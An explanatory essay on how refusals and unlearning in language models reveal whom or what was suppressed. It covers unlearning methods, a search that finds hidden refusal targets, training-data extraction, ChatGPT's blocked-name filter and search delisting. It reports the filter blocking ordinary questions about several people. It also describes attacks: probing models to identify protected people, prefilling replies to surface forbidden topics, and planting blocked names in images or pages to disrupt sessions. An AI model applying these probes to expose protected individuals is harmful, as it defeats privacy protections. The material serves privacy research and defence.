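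For each of three collections, Nguyen and colleagues tested 1,000 documents that were included and 1,000 that were not. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991, depending on the collection and the model. In the best case, it identified 90.6% of the included documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The attack on training data by Hayes and colleagues never had an AUC above 0.7 when models were trained on each text once. Document assistants are easier targets because they look up the document while answering.

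This attack treats "I don't know" as evidence that a document is absent, and a block by a training-data filter as evidence that the text is present. If an assistant gives the same "I don't know" for withheld and missing documents, the attack will classify the withheld ones as missing.

*Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) proposes a defence that also avoids a visible refusal. It detects queries that are unusually similar to a single stored document, silently removes that document from the search results and lets the assistant answer from the rest. But when Nguyen and colleagues tested the detector, it flagged up to 88% of harmless queries in some settings. The assistant would have answered those queries without the document that best matched them.

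## Experiments on models trained to refuse questions about chosen people

Developers can also train a model to refuse, instead of using a separate filter to check its output. The model has to generalise from its training examples, so it may answer some questions about a listed person and refuse some about people who are not listed. Au and colleagues still found the hidden target in all their single-target experiments, using only the text of the model's replies.

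### How developers train refusals

The simplest method is to relabel the forget set. The developer takes questions about listed people, replaces each correct answer with "I don't know" or something similar, and trains the model on the new pairs. For each question, the training lowers

loss = −log P("I don't know" | question)

A model can lower this loss by replying "I don't know" to questions about anyone, and Liu and colleagues found that relabelling made their model refuse questions it should have answered. Their alternative, the Name-Aware Unlearning Framework (NAUF), uses refusals that repeat the person's name, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]." Repeating the name is meant to teach the model which people to refuse to discuss. They used GPT-4 to write 100 of these refusal templates.

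NAUF also creates training examples by swapping names. It takes a question about someone else, inserts a listed person's name and pairs the question with a refusal. It does the same for unlisted people but pairs the question with the original model's answer. The model therefore trains on similar questions paired with a refusal for one name and an answer for another.

Liu and colleagues trained the model on half of the twenty questions about each person and tested it on the other half. They measured how much accuracy the model lost on listed people and how much it kept on everyone else. Most versions of the training also used examples about other people, either to train the model to repeat the correct answers or to penalise it for departing from its original predictions.

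| Training method | Accuracy lost on listed people | Accuracy kept on other people |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", plus correct answers about others | 78% | 68% |
| "I don't know", plus a penalty for departing from the original | 74% | 66% |
| NAUF, plus correct answers about others | 81% | 76% |
| NAUF, plus a penalty for departing from the original | 97% | 63% |
| NAUF, with neither safeguard | 100% | 0.1% |

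*Percentages of the original model's accuracy. The forget set was a tenth of the 466 people the model knew well.*

Even the version of NAUF that best preserved other answers lost about a quarter of its accuracy on people not listed for protection. These scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so they give only a rough idea of p and q. If every lost answer became a refusal, the version that lost 97% on listed people and kept 63% on others would have p = 0.97 and q = 0.37. One refusal would then multiply the odds that a person is listed by only 2.6, compared with 95 in the earlier example.

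Shorter lists made the side effects worse. When the list held 1% of the 466 people, about five, the model trained using NAUF with the penalty kept only 28% of its accuracy on questions about everyone else, compared with 71% when the list held 20%. Liu and colleagues explain that they always used as many examples about other people as about listed ones, so a short list also gave the model few examples of questions it should answer. A developer could presumably narrow the refusals by adding more of these examples, but that would also make it easier to tell who is on the list.

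#### Preference methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Developers normally use it to make chatbots more helpful, but in unlearning the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one is the original answer. Let r(y) be the probability of a reply y under the model being trained, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The loss is then

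DPO loss = −log σ(β × log r(refusal) − β × log r(answer))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to the original. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the answer less likely.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the rejected reply:

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r(answer)^β)

This makes the old answer less likely without specifying a replacement. Training gives each example less weight as its answer becomes less likely, which helps prevent the severe damage that simpler methods can do. With β = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, the weight falls from 1 to about 0.67 once the answer is a thousand times less likely.

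NPO and DPO both protected listed people poorly in tests. Even when the training included correct answers about other people, models trained with NPO lost only 36% of their accuracy on listed people, and those trained with DPO lost 24%. Both sets of models kept about 80% of their accuracy on everyone else.

#### Redirecting activations

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, proposed a method that changes how the model processes a question internally. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. LUNAR records the average activations for questions in the forget set and for reference questions that the model already declines, such as questions about imaginary countries. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

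r = average activation for reference questions − average activation for forget-set questions

LUNAR then retrains part of one layer, usually in the middle of the model, so that the layer adds r to the activations for forget-set questions and leaves the activations for other questions unchanged. The later layers receive activations that resemble those for an unanswerable question, and the model replies that it can't answer. The reference questions can also be harmful requests, which trigger the model's safety refusals. Shen and colleagues found that harmful requests worked better for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning.

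One experiment compared several methods by asking for the date of a contract between two invented companies. The NPO model gave a wrong date, as did a model retrained without the contract. The DPO model replied that it was not sure what the question meant. The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date, and its reply named both companies.

Shen and colleagues count this explicit statement as an advantage. Their scoring is based partly on how closely a reply resembles a set of desirable refusals. On the contract questions, LUNAR scored 0.64 to 0.70, compared with about 0.36 for retrained models. A model can therefore score higher by behaving differently from one that never had the data, which is the difference an outsider looks for.

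### Searching for the target

The attacker in Au and colleagues' study can send questions to the model and read its replies. The attacker also has a set of retained prompts, which are questions known not to be in the forget set, but doesn't have the forget set itself, the original model, the weights or any details of how the developer removed the data.

The attacker has to work out whom or what the developer targeted, and which questions about the target the model learned to refuse, which Au and colleagues call the forgotten prompts. They assume that a developer suppresses only private facts about the target and leaves the public ones, so the target's name also appears in the retained prompts. The attacker therefore always has the right name among the candidates but doesn't know which one it is.

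A method called Targeted Active Search collects names and question types from the retained prompts and combines them into new questions. It scores each reply by how much it resembles a refusal, then updates its estimates of how likely each name is to be the target and how useful each type of question is. A refusal raises the estimate for the name in the question, and an answer lowers it. If a type of question draws refusals about many different names, the search uses it less.

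The search chooses the next question using a standard technique called Thompson sampling. It draws a random value from the range of plausible values for each name and each question type, then combines the name and type with the highest draws. Names that have led to several refusals come up more often, but the search still returns to names it has hardly tested.

A refusal moves the estimates four times as far as an answer. Au and colleagues justify this by arguing that an answer is only weak evidence against a name, but that isn't true if the model almost always refuses questions about the target. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.01, an answer divides the odds by about 20. At the same q, a four-to-one weighting is right if the model refuses about 65% of questions about the target. That rate is plausible here, because the model should still answer questions about the target's public facts.

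The search sends the model the same questions about each leading candidate before choosing one. Otherwise, it might compare a name it had tested thirty times with one it had tested twice. It then combines the chosen name with every type of question, and the questions that the model refuses become the search's reconstruction of the forgotten prompts.

### Results with one target

Au and colleagues applied DPO, NPO and LUNAR to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They ran the search three times for each of these nine combinations on three benchmarks. TOFU contains the fictional authors described earlier, PISTOL contains contracts between invented companies, and DUSK contains synthetic information that partly overlaps between the forget and retain sets. On PISTOL, the target was an ordered pair of companies instead of a single name.

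The search identified the target in every run.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Possible questions | Questions asked | Questions asked with early stopping | Forgotten prompts recovered | Reconstructed prompts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 names | 1,278 | 500 | 285 | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs | 18,216 | 1,000 | 868 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 names | 804,138 | 5,000 | 2,488 | 87% | 58% |

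*Averages over all models and methods. The last two columns refer to the search without early stopping.*

Early stopping ends the search once the leading candidate is clearly ahead of the second. On TOFU, this reduced the number of questions to 0.3% of all possible combinations.

That percentage exaggerates how much work the search itself saves. TOFU's retained prompts use 3,606 wordings, many of which ask for the same thing. Before searching, Au and colleagues used a language model to condense them into 74 types, and kept the 30 that call for a short factual answer. Asking all 30 about each of the 223 names would take 6,690 questions, so the search needed 37% of those with early stopping and 75% without it. With the original wordings, 5,000 questions were still enough to find the target every time on both Llama models, but only half the time on Gemma.

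An outsider can often find the target with simpler strategies too. Choosing the same number of questions at random found the target in 85% of runs on DUSK, but only 30% on PISTOL and 19% on TOFU. A standard algorithm that divides its questions between promising and little-tested candidates succeeded in 85% to 93% of runs.

The figures for recovered prompts include loose matches. Au and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to check whether each reconstructed question matched a forgotten one, and a pair counted as a match if both questions concerned the same person and the same general topic. "When was Jaime Vasquez born?" therefore counted as recovering a question about whether the details of that fictional author's birth were documented. The search recovered most of the topics the model refused to discuss, but not necessarily the exact questions. It also produced many questions that matched nothing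 in the forget set, such as one about veterinary themes in Vasquez's books.

For a real person, the topics a chatbot refuses to discuss could reveal more than the name. If it answers questions about someone's career but refuses questions about their health, an outsider learns what kind of fact somebody wanted to hide. NAUF reveals less because it is meant to make the model refuse every question about a listed person.

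### Results with two targets

Au and colleagues also removed two targets at once, using two pairs on DUSK and two on TOFU. The search always ranked both targets above every other candidate, but it often reported the wrong number of names.

| Benchmark and pair | Runs that reported exactly two names | Runs that reported one | Runs that reported three | Forgotten prompts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
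| DUSK, first pair | 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| DUSK, second pair | 6 of 9 | 2 | 1 | 82% |
| TOFU, first pair | 4 of 9 | 3 | 2 | 59% |
| TOFU, second pair | 7 of 9 | 1 | 1 | 97% |

The search ranks the candidates by refusal rate and reports the names above the largest gap between consecutive rates. One gap is always the largest, so the search would report somebody even if the developer had removed nobody. Au and colleagues did not report a test on a model with no forget set, which would have shown how the highest refusal rate for a name the model was not trained to refuse compares with the rate for a real target. The problem would be more serious with a commercial chatbot, because an outsider doesn't know whether it has a list of names to refuse or how many names are on it.

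### What the search shows about real people

The experiment identified which candidates were on the refusal list. The attacker learned nothing new about whose data the model had been trained on, because every candidate's name came from questions about data the attacker already knew the model had learned.

As a result, the search never had to distinguish the target from obscure people the model declines to answer questions about because it lacks information on them. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that a listed private individual would stand out from other private individuals.

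There were also very few targets. Au and colleagues list a single target per benchmark for the one-target experiments, so the perfect score comes from repeated searches for one pair of companies and two invented people. Liu and colleagues' dataset contains real people whom Llama 3 had already learned about in its original training, but nobody in either study ran the search on that dataset. All the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

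Someone who already suspects a name needs far fewer questions than someone searching for one. The TOFU search used about 22 questions per candidate. At that rate, checking a million names would take 22 million questions, whereas comparing one suspected name with 20 equally well-known ones would take fewer than 500.

#### Why another study found almost nothing

Au and colleagues' results look very different from those of Mou and colleagues, whose text-based test did little better than guessing. But most of the models Mou and colleagues tested had unlearned only one question-answer pair and gave a plausible substitute answer, whereas Au and colleagues removed several questions about each target and searched for refusals.

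GPT-4 judged one answer to each of five questions, while Targeted Active Search could send hundreds or thousands of questions and follow up on suspicious replies. The two studies differ in the amount of data removed, the kind of reply and the number of questions, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. The visible refusals probably explain most of the difference in results.

The results for NPO complicate this explanation. NPO doesn't train a model to refuse, and in Shen and colleagues' tests on PISTOL, the replies of models trained with NPO resembled refusals no more than a retrained model's did. Yet a search for refusals succeeded in every run on Au and colleagues' NPO models. These models presumably replied differently from Shen and colleagues', even though the two papers use the same benchmark and share several authors. Au and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so their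 result for NPO may depend on how they set up the training.

### Why narrow and broad refusals both give the target away

If a model refuses only questions about the target, an outsider who tries enough names will find the one it refuses to discuss. A developer might hope to prevent this by making the model refuse more broadly. Some of the models on PISTOL did so by accident, refusing questions about other contracts that involved one of the two companies, and sometimes about the same pair in reverse order.

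These extra refusals made the search harder. Even asking every possible question identified the right pair in only 89% of runs, because neighbouring pairs drew about as many refusals. Targeted Active Search separated them by asking the same questions about each leading candidate. All the refused pairs in such a group share a company, so an outsider who can't identify the exact pair still learns that company.

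When a model also refuses many questions about unlisted people, each reply gives weaker evidence of who is listed, but still some. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with about five listed people, NAUF lost 93% of its accuracy on those people and 72% on everyone else. If all the lost answers became refusals, one refusal would multiply the odds that a person is listed by only 1.3. But 50 independent questions about a listed person would typically multiply those odds more than a thousandfold. Stray refusals tend to cluster, so the outsider would probably need more than 50 questions. The model would also be nearly useless for questions about anyone.

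*CURaTE*, a system described by Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), leaves the model unchanged and stores a numerical representation of each request to forget something. If a user's question is similar enough to a stored request, the system refuses with a reply such as "I don't know". Bae and colleagues trained the system to compare questions using pairs with similar wording but different meanings, so that it could refuse one and let the model answer the other. This precision keeps the chatbot useful, but it also helps an outsider find out exactly which question someone asked the system to suppress. New requests take effect immediately, so an outsider who keeps asking the same question could also learn when a request arrived.

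Varying the wording of the refusals would not help much, because the search scores their meaning as well as their wording and combines evidence from many replies. Au and colleagues argue that a real defence would need behavioural indistinguishability, where no outsider can tell from the model's outputs whether a question concerns a protected target. They don't propose a way to achieve it. Refusal rates would have to be equal, but that would not be enough, since the replies could still differ in tone, length or accuracy.

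### Suppressing an answer is different from hiding the target

Developers usually judge unlearning by whether the model still gives the old answer. Au and colleagues measured this by the share of words in the original answer that reappeared in the model's reply. For NPO on PISTOL the share was zero, the best possible score, yet the search recovered 96% of the forgotten prompts. For DPO on TOFU the share was 44%, and the search recovered every forgotten prompt. A developer who checked only this share would consider the NPO models safe, although an outsider could discover almost everything they had been trained not to discuss.

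A model may also still contain an answer that it no longer gives. On PISTOL, the NPO models no longer produced any of the words in the original answers, but they still gave those answers an average probability score of 0.51.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested this more directly by training small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, along with questions about half of the people. They then trained the models to reply "I don't know" to questions about particular facts, such as where certain people worked. When given the beginning of a biography instead of a question, the models still completed the suppressed facts with at least 98% accuracy. Training that directly lowered the probability of the correct answers damaged this knowledge more, especially for people whose biographies had appeared less often.

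The researchers think that the models memorised "I don't know" as a response because the phrase had never appeared in their earlier training. It appears many times in the training data of large chatbots, so the result may not apply exactly to them. The models in the experiments had at most 210 million parameters, and the refusal training used only questions.

Changing the language of the question can have a similar effect. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used English questions to try to remove facts about the TOFU benchmark's fictional authors from Llama 3. The model then passed the benchmark's test for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. When they used Hindi questions instead, the model passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages. Their method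 removes part of the weights instead of training refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how often refusals fail to carry over between languages.

If a trained refusal has such a gap, an outsider can learn more than who is on the list. Suppose a chatbot refuses to say where someone works but correctly completes the sentence "She works at". The correct completion suggests that the model learned the fact, which the refusal alone does not, provided that the employer is too specific to be a lucky guess and the chatbot didn't look it up. The outsider then has evidence that the training data included information about her, as well as evidence that she is on the list, and may also have learned where she works.

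### Whether a model can reveal its refusal training

Targeted Active Search has to try names one by one. An outsider could avoid this if they could get the model to reproduce the examples that trained it to refuse, because those contain the names.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can reproduce other examples from this stage of training. Developers usually introduce the special markers around each chat message only after the main training on web text. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's message, it wrote a question and an answer. Many of the pairs it produced this way were close to examples from its later training.

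They generated a million such texts with OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published its training data, and compared them with the 939,000 examples used to teach it to follow instructions. Comparing letters and words found almost no copies, but comparing meaning found at least ten times as many close matches, because it also matched texts with small changes, such as different numbers in the options of a multiple-choice question. Examples were more likely to reappear if the training data contained several versions of them, or if similar text had appeared earlier in training.

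The extracted examples were good enough to train another model. OLMo 2 7B scored 60.5% on a broad test of knowledge after training on about 930,000 of them, compared with 61.2% after training on the real examples. The model trained on extracted examples was much worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50% compared with 66%.

Barbero and colleagues did not report separate results for refusals, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model would reproduce a list of protected names. The wording of the refusals could affect this. In ordinary refusal training, the model learns to produce only the reply, and a reply such as "I don't know" contains no name. NAUF's replies repeat each name in many different sentences. With Liu and colleagues' settings, each listed name would appear in about 100 training replies, counting repeats. This kind of repetition made other examples easier to extract.

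Leaving names out of the replies may not keep a model from revealing them. Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This method doesn't directly train a model to write the questions, but the model still reproduced some of its training questions word for word. In some cases, training raised the probability of the model producing a question from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

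The extraction requires control over the markers, which people have when they run an open-weight model themselves. Commercial chatbots add the markers automatically. Barbero and colleagues think it may be possible to imitate the markers in an ordinary message, but did not test this on a closed model. A short list would also be hard to find among hundreds of thousands of other examples, unless the developer had trained on it separately at the end, as in the unlearning experiments.

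## Name blocks and delistings observed in deployed systems

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat if the name "David Mayer" appeared anywhere in a message. Some users tried to get round this by asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, but got the same error, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Within days, users and reporters had found five more names that had the same effect.

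The block affected only the consumer apps. In a blog post about Ars Technica's article, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models, still handled the names normally. This suggests that a filter in the apps blocked the names and that the models could still write them.

By 3 December, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. Shibu (2024), in *There Are Certain Words That Will Break ChatGPT. I Tried Them*, reported that the other five names still produced the error.

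A New York Times report, republished by Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who would not comment on individual cases but said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, but declined to discuss the circumstances. Because OpenAI called that block a mistake and left the other five names blocked, users had good reason to think that those five blocks were deliberate.

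When some people asked ChatGPT why it refused to say certain names, its replies suggested privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. These replies are not evidence of the real reason, because a model cannot inspect a filter outside it.

The filter existed long before it was publicized. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* recounts that a reader of the technology blog noticed in 2023 that ChatGPT stopped at the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, about a month after Hood threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. The article dismissed Ars Technica's explanation of the blocks as speculation. Ars Technica's reporter replied in the comments that the filter dated from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI knew of the reporting and had not disputed it. OpenAI's silence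 is weak confirmation, but the timing is consistent with the reporter's account.

### What the blocks gave away

These errors were much stronger evidence of list membership than a refusal from a trained model would have been. A stock message that ends the chat looks nothing like the reply of a model that lacks information, and anyone could repeat the test in seconds. Two of the blocked names belonged to people whose work The New York Times cites in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, so 404 Media also entered the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit, and none caused an error. 404 Media did not publish how many names it tried, but the result suggests that q was very low.

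Shibu reported that users found Google's Gemini handled the blocked names without difficulty. If one chatbot readily discusses a person and another stops at the name, the person's obscurity is unlikely to be the reason.

Once people knew which names were blocked, they quickly found public disputes that might explain some of them. The law professor Jonathan Turley had written in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a claim of sexual harassment against him. It placed the incident on a trip that never happened, at a university where he had never taught, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that his name had produced an error for more than a year, that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. News reports explaining the block repeated the accusation, though they made clear that it was false, so a measure presumably meant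 to stop the story from spreading brought it back into the news.

In 2023, the political cartoonist Ted Rall wrote in The Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT had made up a trip to Uganda and a feud with his best friend. He says in *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT* that his name produced the same error after that. Rall believes that OpenAI was punishing him, but his only evidence is the timing. Turley does not think that his own block was retaliation.

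| Blocked name | What the person had made public | What this suggests about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over a false claim about bribery | Probably included text about the real bribery case, in which he was a whistleblower |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote that ChatGPT had invented a harassment claim | Could not have included the article that ChatGPT cited |
| Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using European law to have his data deleted | Very little, since he made a general request |
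| Ted Rall | Wrote that ChatGPT had invented a trip and a feud | Could not have included a true record of either |

*The details about Hood come from TechSpot, and those about Scorza from Techdirt.*

The blocks therefore revealed little about whether the model was trained on text about these people. Its training data probably included text about all four, but anyone could have guessed that without the error, because they are well known and people have written a great deal about them. The model's earlier answers were the best evidence of what it had learned. In Hood's case, it had apparently mixed up the roles in a real scandal, which is hard to explain unless it had learned something about that scandal.

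A block did not show that the person had asked for it. Of the six names found in 2024, at least one, and probably two, were blocked without such a request. Three belonged to people with a public complaint or request. OpenAI called the block on a fourth name a mistake, and the man with the fifth name has said publicly that he never asked for a block.

#### When the name is in the answer

Rall also tried questions that did not contain his full name, such as whether there were any left-wing political cartoonists named Ted. ChatGPT began by confirming that there are left-wing cartoonists, then broke off with the usual error. Most likely, the model was about to write "Ted Rall" and the filter stopped it.

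If so, the block revealed both that the name was on the list and that the model, or a web search it had run, connected the name with the description in the question. Someone could use this to test a private fact by describing an event without naming anyone and seeing whether the reply breaks off where a name should come. An error would suggest that the answer is somebody on the list, and a few more questions might show who. A filter that checks only the user's message would not have this weakness, but it would miss the name whenever the model mentioned it first.

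ChatGPT answered other indirect questions incorrectly. When asked who won a journalism award that Rall received in 1995, it named another cartoonist, and it credited one of Rall's books to a children's author. Rall took these answers as part of the block, but they may be ordinary mistakes. He had no comparable answers from before his name was blocked, and no answers to the same questions through the programming interface.

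#### People who share a name

A filter that matches text cannot tell people with the same name apart. Users speculated about which David Mayer OpenAI had meant, and 404 Media counted five threads about it on one conspiracy forum. One candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used the name as an alias, and the historian's family said that the confusion had disrupted his travel, payments and academic correspondence for years. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to the block, according to Deccan Herald. The tool may not have identified any particular David Mayer.

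A common name gives a person on the list some protection. If 200 people are called J. Smith and one of them is on the list, someone who sees that the name is blocked can infer only a 1 in 200 chance that any particular J. Smith is the one listed, unless something else points to one person. But none of the 200 can use the chatbot for anything involving their own name, and an employer or customer who tries to look one of them up may suspect a scandal.

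People could also exploit the error to disrupt ChatGPT. As TechSpot describes, an attacker could end someone's session with an image that contained a blocked name in barely legible type. A website owner could stop ChatGPT from processing a page by adding one of the names to it.

### What became of the blocks

At least two of the names were still blocked in April 2025. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group, received the same message when it asked ChatGPT about Turley, and again when it asked several times whether ChatGPT was barred from talking about him. Rall reported that month, in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, that his own name was still blocked and that OpenAI had not answered his enquiries.

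In a comment below that column, a reader reports entering "Ted Rall" and getting the error, then entering their own name and getting the error again, followed by the beginning of a description of Rall as a cartoonist and author. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other evidence that the filter hid information without removing it.

These tests do not show whether the names are still blocked in late 2026. On its current help page about removal requests, OpenAI asks people to specify whether they mean a name, an email address, a phone number or a link, but does not explain how it suppresses that detail. A narrower block would cause less trouble for people who share a name, but it would also reveal to an outsider which detail somebody wanted hidden, as with the models that refused only some questions about their targets.

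Turley wrote in December 2024 that only ChatGPT blocked his name, and the users' tests of Gemini are consistent with his claim. The restrictions researchers have found in other chatbots mostly concern subjects or opinions. WGAU's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise leaders who restrict speech. Such a refusal may reveal something about a model's training or its developer's policy.

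### Delisted links, hidden words and forbidden topics

Search engines have faced this problem since 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in Europe could ask them to remove links from the results for their name. A delisted page stays online, and other search terms may still lead to it. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) examines 283 British media pages already known to have been delisted. Many were about violent crime, road accidents, drugs or sexual assault.

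An article about a trial may name the defendant, the victim and several witnesses, any of whom might have asked for the link to be removed. But the link disappears only from searches for the name of the person who asked, so an outsider can search for each name and see which search fails to return the article. Xue and colleagues identified the people behind 80 of the 283 pages, or 28%. They also showed that an outsider can start without a list of affected pages, by collecting articles on subjects that people often want hidden and testing the names in them. In a small test, this method found two delisted links that had not been publicly known and identified the people who had requested their removal.

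A search delisting reveals more than a name block in ChatGPT does. A search engine can only remove a link to a page that exists, so an outsider who notices a missing link can find the article and read it. The list of protected names is in effect drawn from the data, even though requests created it. With a chatbot, the disputed statement may have existed only in one person's conversation.

Developers can also expose a list through the way they store it. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, examined the Copilot extension that programmers install on their own computers. It contained a list of about 1,170 blocked words, stored as hashes, which are codes calculated from the words. A hash is hard to reverse directly, but anyone can hash likely words and look for matches, which is how Dolan-Gavitt recovered most of the list. Names are just as easy to guess,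 so outsiders who got hold of a hashed list of people could recover it the same way, without asking the chatbot any questions.

When a model learns to refuse through training, there is no blocklist file to find, but the model may list the forbidden subjects itself. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote the opening words of the model's reply so that it would continue by naming subjects it should not discuss. Their program then asked about each subject, kept those the model refused, and used them to look for more. They tested the program on Tulu-3-8B, whose published safety training data let them check the results. It found 31 of 36 forbidden topics with 1,000 prompts.

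Targeted Active Search, the method Au and colleagues used to find the names a model refuses, can find a name only if it is among the candidates. The program Rager and colleagues built starts without a candidate list, but it looks for broad topics, which a model has learned from many examples, and a single name might be much harder to draw out. It also requires writing the start of the model's reply, which most chatbot apps do not allow.

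### Why the law encourages blocking

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances and requires organisations to keep that data accurate. A company can delete or correct an entry in an ordinary database, but a language model has no separate entry for each person, and retraining it for every request would be far too expensive. A filter on the output is cheap, takes effect immediately and lets the company show the person who complained that it has acted.

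OpenAI made roughly this argument in the dispute over a public figure's date of birth, saying it could block his name but not correct the date. He had also asked what data OpenAI held on him, and noyb complained that the company had not answered adequately. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had recently added a web form for removal requests, perhaps in response to the criticism.

The complaint noyb filed in March 2025 about the invented murder conviction in Norway may clarify what the law requires. Ireland's data protection regulator is now handling it, according to Jansen's October 2026 analysis, *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. Jansen argues that an invented statement counts as personal data if it appears factual, but not if it appears fictional. If regulators agree, people will have the same rights over a convincing falsehood as over a true record. More of the names on refusal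 lists would then belong to people about whom the model had made something up, so a refusal would be weaker evidence that the training data included information about the person.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out two conditions for a model to be anonymous and so outside the GDPR. Under its Opinion 28/2024, the chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

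Blocking a name in an app would do little to meet these conditions. The information stays in the model's weights, and in the ChatGPT case the model could still produce the names through the API. The Board also lists membership inference as an attack developers should test for, and a blocklist drawn from the training data would make that attack easier.

Hood, who is Australian, and Turley and Rall, who are American, had all complained of false statements that damaged their reputations. Fear of a defamation claim is therefore a more obvious motive for blocking their names than European law, which cannot explain all the blocks. A filter on the name also deals with the risk of such a claim.

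According to OpenAI's help page, reviewers of removal requests give more weight to sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion, and to information about someone who was a child at the time. Statements that are clearly wrong or out of date are also more likely to qualify for removal. OpenAI says it cannot investigate disputed facts independently. A successful request may therefore concern a true and painful fact or a complete invention, and an outsider cannot tell which from the model's refusal.

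### What a few known names cannot settle

People tried the names of celebrities, journalists and anyone who had quarrelled with OpenAI, and reporters wrote about the ones that failed, so the names that became public were not a random sample. This search also missed some names. Rall's was not among the six that circulated in December 2024, although by his account it had been blocked since 2023. Any private individuals on the list would be much less likely to be discovered, because few people would think to try their names.

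Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the list was. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, 98% of which the company completed at least in part, and 76,626 correction requests. Most of these presumably came from users asking about their own account data. The figures do not show how many people asked to be kept out of ChatGPT's answers, so the known names could be most of the list or a tiny part of it.

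These cases also cannot be used to estimate p. Outsiders could identify a listed name only by the error it triggered, so they would have mistaken any listed name that the filter missed for an unlisted one. Rager and colleagues could count the five topics their program missed because they had the training data for comparison. For ChatGPT, the only confirmation came from OpenAI's remark about "David Mayer". If the company had stayed silent about that name too, people might still be citing the error as proof that someone called David Mayer had asked to be forgotten.

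## Giving the same refusal to everyone in a public category

Users could find ChatGPT's blocked names because it answered questions about nearly everyone else. A developer can remove that contrast by refusing the same questions about everyone in a category that outsiders can recognise. Under this approach, called uniform refusal, a chatbot might decline every request for a private individual's home address, whether or not the person has complained and whether or not the model knows the address.

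The system has to decide whether to refuse before it consults a list or lets the model start on an answer. If a user requests a home address, and facts that anyone could look up show that the person is a private individual, the system refuses. If the model answered first and the system stepped in only when an address came out, users would get "I don't know" for some people and a refusal for others. Each refusal would then show that the model had produced an address.

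When the system applies the rule without exception, p and q are both 1 within the category. A refusal then doesn't change the odds that someone is on the list, however often an outsider asks. It also doesn't reveal whether the training data includes that person, because people who are absent from the data get the same reply. The asker could have predicted the refusal, as with a simulatable auditor.

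Giving the same refusal to everyone in a public category works only if outsiders can tell who belongs to it. A local councillor, a retired footballer and the owner of a popular restaurant might each count as private or public. Suppose the system refuses all questions about listed people in this grey area and 5% of questions about the rest. A refusal then multiplies the odds that someone is listed by 20, which raises an estimated probability of 0.1% to about 2%. The developer can shrink the grey area with a cruder test, such as whether someone has ever held elected office, but it will classify some people oddly.

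### "Neither confirm nor deny"

US government agencies have long given this kind of reply to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. In the 1970s, the CIA used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to retrieve part of a Soviet submarine. When someone requested records about the mission, the agency would "neither confirm nor deny" that it had any, according to *We FOIA’d every federal agency for their ‘Glomar’ responses*, an analysis by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Lawyers now call this a Glomar response. A federal appeals court considered it in 1976, and the same court, the D.C. Circuit (2024), allowed the CIA to use it again to protect intelligence sources and methods.

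A Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, also protects individuals. In 1986 guidance, the US Department of Justice applied it to law enforcement files, because the mere existence of a file on someone can carry a stigma. The department called the response extraordinary and allowed it only when confirming or denying that records exist would itself reveal protected information. OGIS (2024), the federal office that oversees compliance with the Freedom of Information Act, lists personal privacy and national security among the topics that most often lead to this response.

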